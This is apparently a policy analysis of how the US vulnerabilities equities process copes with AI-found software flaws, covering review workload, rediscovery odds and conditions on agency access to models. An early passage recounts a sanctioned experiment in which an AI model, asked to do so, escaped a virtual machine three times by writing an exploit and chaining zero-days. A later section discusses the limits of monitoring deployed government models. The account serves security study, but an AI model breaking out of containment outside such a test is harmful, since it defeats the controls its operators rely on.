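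Congress would not learn of that queue from the yearly figures. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* defines a vulnerability as any weakness that "could be exploited", which would probably include many raw findings. But the required report counts only flaws that agencies submit or exclude under the charter's listed exemptions, so a finding that an agency never confirms appears in neither total. The law's 30-day rule on reporting changes to submission criteria helps more, because a new NSA rule on raw AI findings ought to count as such a change.

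An experiment in August shows two more gaps. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on disclosure policy, recounts how Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits asked a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine. This is a simulated computer that should keep whatever runs inside it away from the real one. The model worked for about 12 hours, while Dinaburg's job was to restart the real computer when it froze. It escaped three times:

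- It first used a flaw that had been public for a few weeks. No exploit was public, so the model wrote one.
- After Dinaburg installed a full update of the system's core, the model combined two bugs in a networking library. One was a listed flaw that his operating system still shipped unrepaired. The library's developers had fixed the other without ever giving it an identifier.
- After he rebuilt the relevant software from its latest source code, the model combined three zero-days with a bug that developers had already fixed. The fix had not reached his system because nobody had recognised the bug as a security problem.

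If an NSA analyst had run this test, the first escape would have produced nothing to submit, and the second probably nothing either. That is reasonable when the makers know about a flaw, because they can already act on it. But it is unclear under the definition whether developers who fixed a bug without recognizing the danger were "aware" of the vulnerability. If they were, an agency could learn that a forgotten fix was urgent and have no duty under the charter to pass that on.

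The third escape would have produced three submissions to the board. Members might judge each zero-day tolerable by itself and keep all three secret, although together they let an attacker out of the virtual machine. The board can consider flaws together, but the published steps don't require it to. The danger here also depended on another bug that the board would never review.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 findings

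No public figure shows how many flaws the NSA finds with AI, so 10,000 a year is only an illustration, but it isn't far-fetched. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* puts reports of AI-found flaws in single or double digits through most of 2025, and then at more than 500 from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to *Policy Pulse*, Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects by 26 August, and its models had found more.

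Over 250 working days a year, 10,000 findings come to 40 a day. If each of the ten departments and agencies on the board spent one hour on each finding, they would need 400 staff hours a day, or 50 full-time people. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023. At ten hours each, those would have taken 390 hours, slightly less than one day of the new workload. The comparison is rough because the number of flaws the board reviewed that year is secret, but even 100 reviews would have taken only 1,000 hours, or two and a half days of the new workload.

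Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. Only agencies with an interest in a flaw have to respond, and if three respond in a typical case, 15 reviewers are enough. But one hour is probably too little for a disputed case. If members disagree about 5 per cent of the findings, the board gets 500 disputes a year, or about 42 at each monthly meeting. If the government keeps 9 per cent of the flaws, in line with the old official figure, it also adds 900 retained flaws a year. After three years with no releases, officials would have 2,700 decisions to review annually, or about 11 every working day.

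Willcockson argued in 2021 that people could not feasibly consider every flaw at the volumes she foresaw. That looks overstated at 10,000 findings, since the US government could afford 50 reviewers. It would be harder to find 50 people with the right clearances who understand both hospital equipment and foreign intelligence, and a reviewer with one hour per flaw would mostly be checking the recommendation of the agency that found it. Her argument is much stronger at 100,000 findings, which would take 500 reviewers.

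A faster board also would not get flaws repaired faster. Only 421 (18 per cent) of the 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by late August were known to be patched. Anthropic said that independent human review limited the pace of its disclosures. The same need for review would limit how fast the government could responsibly report most of its own findings.

### Proposals to repair the procedure

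Willcockson saw the problem early, pointing to CHESS, a DARPA program that aimed to let people with little training find zero-days with the help of software. She proposed that the president have experts from the affected agencies design a new process that could handle more flaws, and that Congress put it into law. The law would keep disclosure as the default, send flaws to the makers of the affected products rather than to the public, and require the annual report to go to Congress. The weakness of her proposal is that she rejected human review of each flaw but left the central question of what should replace it to the experts.

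In June 2026 the security company Rapid7 presented a paper on flaw-handling standards to the White House. The summary, *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), calls for updates to the equities process but doesn't list them. It also proposes changes to the records that defenders use, some of which would apply to the equities process too. One is to recognise a flaw as exploitable when a model has demonstrated an attack and someone has verified it. Another is to record which flaws an attacker could combine, because severity scores can miss a serious attack built from minor flaws. Rapid7 sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in more detailed records, but Dinaburg's experiment supports the point about combinations.

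The rule on demonstrated attacks would reduce the uncertainty about raw findings, but an agency could avoid review by not asking its model for a demonstration. A time limit might work better. An agency could have 30 days to test a finding, after which it would have to submit it for review or send it to the product's maker marked as unconfirmed.

Deciding on errors in batches is the most modest way to reduce the workload. If a model finds 30 errors in the router's software, the board could judge them together and work out only once how many clinics own the router. Reviewers would also see which errors can be used together, which would partly address the British commissioner's concern about combined risk.

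But the agency that submits a batch also chooses its contents. It could put one very dangerous flaw among 29 trivial ones and recommend keeping them all. Members could guard against this by letting any agency pull out a flaw for separate review, though they would then have to read the whole batch. Batching also requires knowing which products contain the same code. At the CVE Program's forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make this difficult even for known flaws.

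A larger change would be to disclose flaws in whole classes of software automatically. Home routers, medical devices and widely used open-source libraries might go on a list, and agencies would send any confirmed flaw in them straight to the maker. The board would hear only requests for an exception. If agencies asked to keep 500 of the 10,000 flaws, the board would hear two cases a day instead of 40. This would extend the idea behind the charter's exemption for flaws found through research.

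Katie Moussouris's doubts about any reliable risk formula apply here too. If Microsoft can't tell where all its code ends up, officials will struggle to list every product a hospital depends on. But an imperfect list can still cover the obvious cases, and the board can review the rest. Intelligence officials would have a more direct complaint. The foreign ministry uses the same router as the clinics, and an automatic rule would give up access to the ministry's traffic without anyone weighing its value. To meet that complaint, exceptions would have to be easy enough to get, but not so easy that the rule stops being automatic.

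Automatic disclosure could also overwhelm the people who write the patches. Participants in the forum described false positives, duplicates and invented flaws, and said automation had brought only limited relief. Stig Palmquist, speaking about open-source maintainers, said long AI-written reports can make real findings harder to assess. The government could reduce the burden by sending short reports with a proof, a test and a proposed fix. Chris Nims of Capital One said about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, although people still reviewed them. Ken Williams of Broadcom warned that a model can find a real flaw and still recommend a poor fix. So an automatic disclosure rule should probably apply only to confirmed flaws, and agencies would need staff to confirm them.

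Retention deadlines would make disclosure the default for flaws that the government keeps. The agency would have to tell the maker after, say, 90 days unless the board voted to extend the deadline, rather than wait for a yearly review. President Obama's review panel made a similar recommendation in 2013, that the government use such flaws only briefly.

An operation against a well-defended target can take longer than 90 days to prepare, so agencies would often ask for more time. If they asked every time, 900 retained flaws would produce 3,600 votes a year instead of 900. The deadline saves work only if most flaws expire without a vote. Agencies might also treat it as permission to use every flaw freely for 90 days. An agency with a good model could let one router flaw expire and replace it with another. The maker would then get a steady supply of reports while the agency kept its access.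 The maker's customers would still be better off than under the present rule, because the reported flaws would get fixed.

The president could make each of these changes alone, but a later president could drop them just as easily, which is the main argument for a statute. Congress has come close to passing a modest one. Willcockson lists the Cyber Vulnerability Disclosure Reporting Act, which passed the House but went no further, along with the PATCH Act, which failed. Representative George Whitesides introduced a newer bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, on 27 August 2026 to set requirements for agreements between AI developers and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Policy Pulse* suggested that it could settle whether anyone must disclose the flaws that models find, although the bill's text was not yet public. Because the bill would amend the law that governs the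 institute, it might not bind the NSA.

The usual objection to a statute is that it would fix definitions while the technology is changing quickly. A law written in 2024 would probably not have dealt with a model that finds a dozen flaws in six hours. Healey and Daniel also want the process changed because AI is finding so many flaws, but that does not settle what a law should contain. Congress could limit the problem of outdated definitions by legislating only the duty to submit, the default of disclosure and a deadline, while officials define what counts as a finding in regulations that they review each year. The officials could then narrow that definition until few AI findings qualified, and the existing 30-day rule would alert the intelligence committees but not the public.

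## Whether keeping a flaw secret still pays when AI can find it again

An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it while the agency still needs it. For years officials relied on judgement to assess that risk. The NSA, for example, judged whether a flaw was NOBUS ("nobody but us"), meaning that only it could exploit the flaw. In 2017 two research teams published measurements of rediscovery, which occurs when someone independently finds a flaw that another party is keeping secret. Their data predate AI models that were good at finding flaws, so the figures are a baseline rather than an estimate of the rate in 2026.

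### Two measurements from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied some 200 zero-days and the exploits built for them. The collection ran from 2002 to 2016, and RAND did not say who supplied it, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The researchers checked which flaws had since become public and estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. They also estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile within a year.

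A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to the key findings reproduced by Durusau, a blogger. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted a long or short life. This makes NOBUS judgements difficult, because they require predicting which flaws will last.

The RAND researchers concluded that disclosing a flaw may give users only modest protection. Keeping some flaws secret could therefore be reasonable for an organisation that wants both to defend its own systems and to break into other people's. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that the risk of someone else finding the same flaw within ninety days was below 1 per cent, but that the dataset was small and possibly unrepresentative.

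*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery. According to Naked Security, it used more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL. All had been reported so that the makers could fix them, and the researchers looked for flaws that more than one person had reported. The revised version of October 2017 put the share at 12.7 per cent overall, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. The original version, published that July, had put it at 15 to 20 per cent within a year. It also found that a few flaws were much easier to find than the rest, with about 6 per cent of the Android flaws turning up again three or more times in a single year.

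The results differ largely because the two teams studied different kinds of flaw. RAND studied flaws that came with working exploits, and whoever collected them had probably thrown out shallow errors that a maker would soon notice. Herr's team studied flaws in popular products that many people were searching at once, some for cash rewards. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure, perhaps because a new release or testing tool had led several people to the same error. Makers also repair reported flaws, which leaves others less time to find them, so the rediscovery rate might have been higher for flaws left unrepaired.

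Neither study could measure how often a rival service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what matters most to an equities board. RAND's measure missed secret discoveries altogether. But Lawfare pointed out that it could also be too high, because many of the people who publish flaws are researchers who want them fixed, and they far outnumber rival spy agencies.

The July version of *Taking Stock* tried to estimate the harm anyway. Herr and colleagues combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was using, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US was keeping secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

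Healey's figures allow a rough check. If the NSA held 60 flaws and others found 20 per cent of them in a year, that would be 12 flaws, or 30 per cent of the 40 zero-days that researchers caught in 2015 by the lowest count. With 50 flaws, a rate of 12.7 per cent and the higher count of 54 zero-days, the share falls to 12 per cent. Both calculations assume that everyone who found one of these flaws used it in an attack and was caught, so the true share was probably well below a third. Even a few such cases a year would mean that people were attacked through flaws their government could have had fixed. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery this common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively.

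### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

Suppose the chance that someone else finds a flaw is *p* each year. The chance that the flaw stays exclusive for *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*, and the chance that someone else finds it within that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Chance per year | Basis | Found within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND's yearly figure | 6% | 11% | 25% |
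| 13.5% | RAND's average life of 6.9 years | 14% | 25% | 52% |
| 20% | Top of the range in the July version of *Taking Stock* | 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | Illustration only | 50% | 75% | 97% |

RAND's two main figures do not fit the same constant rate. If outsiders found 5.7 per cent of flaws every year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, but an average life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13.5 per cent a year. The likely reason is that flaws that are easy to find drop out of any stockpile, leaving many that have already lasted a long time. A board usually decides about a newly found flaw, so even in 2017, 5.7 per cent probably understated the risk that outsiders would find it.

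The yearly chance of rediscovery can also change while an agency is holding a flaw. Suppose the NSA kept the imaginary router's missing length check secret in 2021, when that chance was 5.7 per cent, and it jumped to 50 per cent in 2026. The flaw had about a 75 per cent chance of lasting the first five years, but only about 37 per cent of lasting all six. AI therefore affects old decisions to keep a flaw as well as new ones.

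### How AI changes the odds

Whether rediscovery becomes more likely when everyone's tools improve depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a good search could find 60 flaws in the router's software, and a rival's search finds 15 of them. If all the flaws are equally easy to find, the chance that the rival has the one the NSA is keeping is 15 in 60, or 25 per cent. Now suppose both sides get a better model, which brings deeper flaws within reach and raises the total to 600. If the rival finds 150 of them, the chance is still 25 per cent.

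A higher rediscovery rate is more likely in practice, partly because some flaws are easier to find than others. A model that ranks files by how promising they look will start with the login code, and so will the next team's model. How the agency found a flaw also helps show how likely rivals are to find it. For a flaw that took an NSA expert months to find in 2012, rivals might have needed someone equally good. But if the NSA found it in 2026 by running a commercial model overnight, rivals will soon have models that can do the same.

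The risk that someone else will find a flaw also rises with the number of searchers. If 20 independent teams each have a 3 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. Teams that use the same model will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so their searches are not independent. This lowers the risk for flaws the model misses and raises it for flaws it has already found once.

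Age and obscurity also protect a flaw less than they used to. In *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge*, Geenens (2026) writes that security teams long assumed some errors were too buried, old or proprietary for anyone to find, and that AI is challenging this assumption. He works for Radware, which sells security products, but the 27-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD supports his claim.

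An agency can now test the skill part of a NOBUS judgement instead of guessing. It could give several widely available models the router's software without any hint and count how often they find the length check. If a model succeeds in only 1 per cent of runs, a rival that makes 300 runs has a 95 per cent chance of finding it. At the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, 300 runs would cost about $6,000. If no model finds the length check, the test would be less informative, since next year's model may succeed.

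### Signs that finders are colliding

Bug collisions, in which two parties hold the same flaw, were a concern before Mythos. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compared how the United States and China obtain hacking tools. According to the report's summary on the Atlantic Council website, governments "can almost never be sure" that a capability is unique, because bug collisions have increased, the market is secretive and buyers prefer complete chains of exploits. If a chain uses three flaws and each has a 20 per cent chance of rediscovery in a year, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will be rediscovered that year.

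Events in 2026 also suggest that separate searches can find the same flaws. Participants in the CVE Program's July forum complained about duplicate reports, and the government built Gold Eagle partly to remove them. In April alone, Microsoft's search of its own code with Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, its collaboration software, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. By the end of that month, the NSA was reportedly searching Microsoft's products with the same model, so it may well have found some of the same flaws.

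Some programmers have stopped relying on secrecy even for the few weeks it takes to coordinate a fix. In a discussion on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), the Linux developer Willy Tarreau said that months earlier he had predicted "the death of embargoes", the agreed delays before a flaw is made public. He now releases fixes at once and leaves unneeded details out of the notes. Another participant replied that this hides security fixes from people who package the software for others, so they miss some. A quiet fix could close a flaw that a spy agency was using without anyone publicly reporting a rediscovery, though the agency could still use the flaw against anyone who had missed the fix.

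Collisions are therefore probably more frequent than in 2017, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate, so the 50 per cent in the table is still an illustration.

### The case for disclosing more

Critics of retention can cite the higher odds of rediscovery, because a flaw that rivals will probably find within a year or two gives the agency less intelligence and exposes its own citizens sooner. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* added in 2017 that each rediscovery makes the maker more likely to learn of the flaw, so some flaws "go stale" quickly. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) applies a similar argument to AI.

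They can also argue that an agency loses less by disclosing a flaw, because it can find another. *Policy Pulse* reports that an AI system built by Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, found more than 100 real critical flaws in two days during one investigation. Healey estimates that before 2014 the NSA may have paid between $100,000 and $1 million for one flaw. If a model can find a substitute for a few thousand dollars, the agency could report the length check to the router's maker and still read the foreign ministry's traffic through a different flaw.

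These two arguments for disclosure depend on opposite conditions. If software contains a great many findable flaws, an agency can easily replace one it discloses, but a rival is less likely to find the same one. If few flaws are left, rivals will often find the same ones, but the agency will struggle to replace what it discloses. Either condition is enough to support disclosure, because a secret is short-lived when flaws are few and easy to replace when there are many. The benefit to users differs, though. Fixing one flaw makes a router noticeably safer if it has 60, but hardly safer if it has 6,000.

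Some evidence suggests that steady repair makes software harder to attack. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the probability of rediscovery to measure how hard flaws were to find in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox. It concluded that finding and patching flaws clearly made it harder for attackers to find others. Both browsers are unusually well maintained, so the result may not apply to a home router.

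### The case for keeping more

Defenders of retention can draw the opposite conclusion from the same surge in flaws, because disclosure helps users only if somebody writes a patch and the users install it, and both groups are overloaded. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that by 13 November the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in one monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos had found. The US government's database of flaws can't keep pace either, and Rapid7 notes that the officials who run it now prioritize the riskiest entries.

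Rushed repairs can also do damage. Within about a week in November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests hurried patching caused them, although that does not establish the cause of each outage. According to Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, a large share of websites went down in October during a week of alarm over PHP, which runs nearly 70 per cent of sites.

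Makers with hundreds of reports badly need to know which flaws work in a real attack. An agency that has built a reliable exploit for a flaw knows that it does, so its report should go to the front of the queue. The argument that one more report from the NSA would wait at the back and protect few people is therefore a better excuse for withholding minor or unconfirmed findings than for withholding the flaws the agency most wants to use.

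Slow patching does change the calculation for the router. Suppose two million are in use and each year the owners of 20 per cent of the unpatched ones install the update. Assume, as before, that attackers are sure to work out a disclosed flaw from the patch. The table shows the expected number of routers that still have the flaw when somebody outside the government knows about it.

| After | Flaw disclosed | Kept, 5.7% yearly chance of rediscovery | Kept, 50% yearly chance |
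|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 million | 0.1 million | 1 million |
| 2 years | 1.3 million | 0.2 million | 1.5 million |
| 5 years | 0.7 million | 0.5 million | 1.9 million |

At the RAND rate, secrecy leaves fewer routers exposed than disclosure even after five years, but at 50 per cent disclosure is safer from the second year. An official could accept that patching is slow and still conclude that AI has made it hard to defend keeping a flaw secret for long. Counting routers sold later, which the table leaves out, would strengthen the case for disclosure at either rate.

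The other argument for keeping more flaws secret is that if they expire faster, an agency has to collect more of them to maintain the same access. An agency with a stock of 50 needs about three replacements a year if it loses 5.7 per cent of them annually, but 25 if it loses 50 per cent. Political demand may also lead agencies to keep more. Zetter wrote in early 2025 that the Trump administration had promised more offensive cyber operations, which could increase the government's demand for zero-days.

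This explains why agencies may want to retain more flaws, but it is a poor reason to let them. The stock would stay at 50, yet outsiders would find about 25 of those flaws each year instead of three, and some would use them in attacks.

### What the 2026 figures show

The best public data on what happens to AI-found flaws come from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* summarises its report on the first half of 2026. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, roughly the same rate as for all flaws. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become published entries in the standard list of flaws, and attackers had exploited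 one of those.

Patrick Garrity, who did the research, thought that, so far, AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His other figures mostly support this view. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as before, although the number published had risen steeply. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were already using by the day of publication fell from 28.9 per cent in 2025 to 23.4 per cent. But the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

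The low share suggests that disclosing a typical AI-found flaw prevents few attacks, as defenders of retention say. But it also weakens their claim that disclosure mostly helps attackers, because attackers ignored almost 99 per cent of the published flaws. The router table is based on the assumption that a disclosed flaw is always dangerous, so it overstates the risk of disclosing a typical one.

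The flaws an agency keeps are unusual, however, because they give useful access to real targets, and other attackers want such access too. Network edge devices, which include routers, accounted for 68 of the nearly 500 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws. The average of 1.3 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone else found the length check.

VulnCheck's figure also comes from a biased sample. People mostly credit AI for a flaw when a defender has found and reported it, and criminals do not announce that they used a model. If attackers were quietly using flaws they had found with AI, few of those flaws would appear among the 1,061.

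In May 2026, Google said that several criminal groups working together had used AI to help find a flaw in a popular open-source system and build an exploit for it, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). The flaw let them get past the second login step. Google worked with the system's maker to patch it before the groups could use it widely. In June, Google told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that this was the only confirmed case it had observed, but that it could infer that states were doing the same. The inference is reasonable, since states have more money and skill than criminals, but it does not show which flaws states know about.

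Google's wider data are less reassuring than VulnCheck's. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast flaws are found and exploited, and which types are found. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that AI-found flaws were more likely to let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely. Part of this difference may come from what people ask models to look for. Spy agencies would most like to keep flaws of this type secret, and a worm like WannaCry needs them.

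Data from before Mythos show no sign of a surge in zero-day use. Google counted 90 zero-days in use during 2025, down from a record 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). That count includes only detected attacks, and it predates the models most relevant here.

The repair figures look worse than the exploitation figures. *Policy Pulse* reports that by July Glasswing had found 6,202 flaws rated high or critical in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that reviewers had confirmed 90.6 per cent of those they had checked. In November VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 per cent. Anthropic had already counted 421 patched flaws by late August, so the two counts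 must be based on different definitions of a fix or cover different flaws. On either count, the great majority of flaws were still open.

Such a backlog is useful to an agency that hacks. Thousands of flaws are now known to a developer and a maintainer but can still be used against every user, and the 2017 charter does not require a review of a flaw once the maker knows about it. An agency that learns of these flaws, or finds them again, may be able to operate for months without keeping any zero-days. That weakens the operational case for keeping true zero-days, but users remain exposed while they wait for a patch.

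### Healey and Daniel's challenge to the process

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel called for changes to the US process under a title about "moving beyond" it, although neither habitually opposes the process. Daniel used to chair its review board, and Healey had defended the government against the charge of hoarding zero-days.

Two months earlier, Healey (2026) had suggested in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that AI may bring back the conditions of the early 2000s, when widespread flaws caused more incidents than deceptive intrusions did. He recalled a week in January 2003 when the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet to patch against a worm. If he is right, keeping a flaw in a common product secret becomes more dangerous, because whoever finds it next may use it against everyone at once. The United States learned of this danger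 from EternalBlue, when only one such tool was in circulation.

A paper abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes growing tension between offensive and defensive interests. It calls for a coordinated national and international effort that includes software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency services. This would help with repairs, but somebody would still have to decide which flaws a government may keep secret.

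The rediscovery formula supports reviewing retained flaws more often than once a year. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 50 per cent, someone else is as likely as not to find a retained flaw before the next annual review. The chance is about 16 per cent over three months and 6 per cent over one month. More frequent reviews would add to the board's already heavy workload, so it would need to keep fewer flaws or let most of them expire automatically.

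### Flaws still worth keeping

Keeping a flaw secret is easiest to defend when almost nobody at home uses the product. A flaw in a foreign army's radio software, or in the program a criminal gang uses to control computers it has hijacked, exposes few Americans or Britons even if someone else finds it quickly. Telling the maker would mainly help the target. The agency still has to check the product's components, because military software may contain the same open-source library as a hospital's.

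A flaw may also stay exclusive because exploiting it requires something a model cannot supply, such as access to a cable in an allied country. AI erodes an advantage in skill very quickly, but the NSA might keep a flaw that depends on such access secret for years with modest risk, except to traffic that crosses a rival's own cables.

Using a flaw briefly in an urgent case is defensible even for some common products. If a terrorist cell uses the router and the NSA needs three weeks of access, the chance of rediscovery in that time is about 4 per cent at the 50 per cent yearly rate. Three weeks is also short compared with the two months the maker might need for a patch. The argument gets weaker each time the agency asks for another three weeks.

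Products their makers no longer support, which Britain exempts from its process, are a harder case. Disclosure could reveal the flaw to attackers without giving owners a fix. But owners who know the danger can replace an old router or block outside access to its login page. Keeping the flaw secret makes the most sense when owners can do neither, as with a machine built into a factory, and the agency can confidentially protect the most important sites.

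The missing length check in a current home router meets only one of these tests, urgency, and only for a few weeks. Millions of people depend on the router at home, anyone who can reach the login page can use the flaw, the maker can fix it, and a model would check that code first.

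## Conditions on agency access and who can enforce them

If an agency can justify keeping the router flaw secret for only a few weeks, it ought to tell the maker soon afterwards. The 2017 charter doesn't guarantee that, so a developer or a legislature might set conditions on access to the AI model that finds such flaws.

### Six possible conditions

The simplest condition is to supply the model only to an agency that does not hack. If CISA has the model and the NSA does not, nobody using it to search the router's software has a hacking operation that a patch would end. But the NSA also protects classified networks, which would be less secure without the model. A developer could instead license it to the NSA's defenders alone. The agency's reorganisation might make that condition easier to write. In September unnamed sources told Matishak that the NSA was replacing its directorates with five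 "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. They expected the agency's elite hacking group to join the global intelligence centre. A licence could name the cybersecurity centre, but its staff could still pass a finding to the hackers, and the hackers could use another company's model.

A developer could also let the whole agency use the model, but only to find and fix flaws. That would bar the agency from using the model to write an exploit for an operation. But an analyst protecting a clinic could still find the missing length check and mention it to a colleague, who then writes the exploit by hand. The limit therefore has to cover how the agency uses the findings as well as how it uses the model.

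A disclosure deadline would probably help router owners most. If the terms gave the NSA 90 days to tell the software's maker about any flaw the model found in widely used software, the agency could exploit the flaw for three months but not for years. But its lawyers might read "widely used" narrowly, or its analysts might find the flaw again with a rival's model and treat the second discovery as exempt. A statute could close that last gap by covering every flaw the agency finds, whichever tool it uses, which would be hard to do in a contract with one supplier.

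Separate teams and complete logs would make the other conditions possible to check, but would not by themselves get anything fixed. A log could record who asked the model to examine the router, what it reported and who later opened the report. But staff could still share findings in conversation without leaving a record, and both teams would still answer to the same director.

Inspectors could then test a sample of the findings. If an agency had 1,000 confirmed findings and had improperly withheld 50 from review, an inspector who picked 50 at random would have more than a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the log lists every finding. An agency that ran its sensitive searches on an unlogged copy of the model would pass the same inspection, so inspectors would also need access to its machines and staff.

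Yearly counts would show the public whether disclosure was rising or falling as the tools improved. The counts would have to separate findings by severity and include the time from discovery to disclosure to avoid the weaknesses of the NSA's 91 per cent figure. Foreign intelligence services would learn roughly how productive the agency's tools are, which seems a minor drawback.

### What the developers' terms contain

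Anthropic's terms for military users are unusually well documented because the company sued the Pentagon in March 2026. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the usage policy that applied in January to companies supplying Anthropic's Claude models to the Pentagon. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but neither prohibition concerns software flaws.

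So Anthropic had accepted offensive hacking by military customers before it announced Mythos. If similar terms covered Mythos, the NSA's reported offensive work with it broke no promise to Anthropic, regardless of what Project Glasswing's other members understood. The terms for Mythos are unpublished and may differ.

The evidence about OpenAI and Google is thinner. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services. The order would cover new agreements with OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reportedly won some safety clauses, but an internal memo attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei was writing about a rival that had just made a deal as his own company lost one. None of this shows how either company's terms treat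 software flaws. But a clause permitting any lawful use would be hard to reconcile with a duty to disclose flaws, because US law generally allows the NSA to keep them secret.

Partial versions of all six conditions exist, most of them in government rules and not in developers' terms.

| Condition | Closest existing example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supply only the defensive body | CISA has its own access to Mythos Preview | The NSA got the model too |
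| Limit the purpose | Anthropic's two prohibitions for military users | Offensive hacking is allowed |
| Disclose by a deadline | The 2017 charter gives agencies seven working days, where possible | The period starts only after a decision to disclose |
| Separate teams and logs | The August framework reportedly tracks who uses a model before release | Hackers may still learn what defenders find |
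| Admit inspectors | Britain's commissioner audits the Equities Process | He can't order a disclosure |
| Publish yearly counts | US law requires the numbers disclosed and known to be patched | The number submitted stays secret |

### Enforcing terms on a classified network

Anthropic supplies national security users with special models called Claude Gov. The company told the court that after handing over a model, it cannot read the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an NSA analyst used Claude Gov to search the router's software and kept the result, Anthropic would not see the prompt or the answer.

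Anthropic had a motive to stress how little it could do, since the Pentagon claimed the company could interfere with military operations. But the government did not rebut this evidence, and it later told the court that real-time access to the model was not its "true concern".

Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that records a risk score for prompts, although Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The department could let a cleared inspector read the scores and the prompts behind them without sending either to the company. The scores cover prompts, not what happens to the findings, so they might not help much with equities decisions. A better record would track each confirmed flaw until someone reported it to the maker or the review board.

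A developer that suspected a breach would also have trouble proving it in court. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. In a 2011 case about a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents a fair trial of a contract dispute, judges should leave both sides where they stood before the lawsuit. If the dispute were over a condition requiring an agency to disclose a flaw, the agency would usually be able to keep the flaw secret.

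The developer's strongest remedy is to withhold the next model. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, so the agency needs a newly trained one to keep up. If the agency uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer can also cut off access, as Anthropic did to all users of Mythos 5 in June to comply with export controls. Either step would hurt the agency's defenders as much as its hackers, and would come too late for anyone attacked through a flaw the agency had already kept secret.

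Legislators and official inspectors are better placed than developers to enforce conditions on access, because they can hold clearances and the agency can't replace them with someone more accommodating, as it could a supplier. The NSA has an inspector general, and the congressional intelligence committees already receive secret reports on the vulnerabilities equities process. They could require the agency to report figures on its AI searches for vulnerabilities without waiting for a developer to discover a breach.

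### Do engineers inside the agency help?

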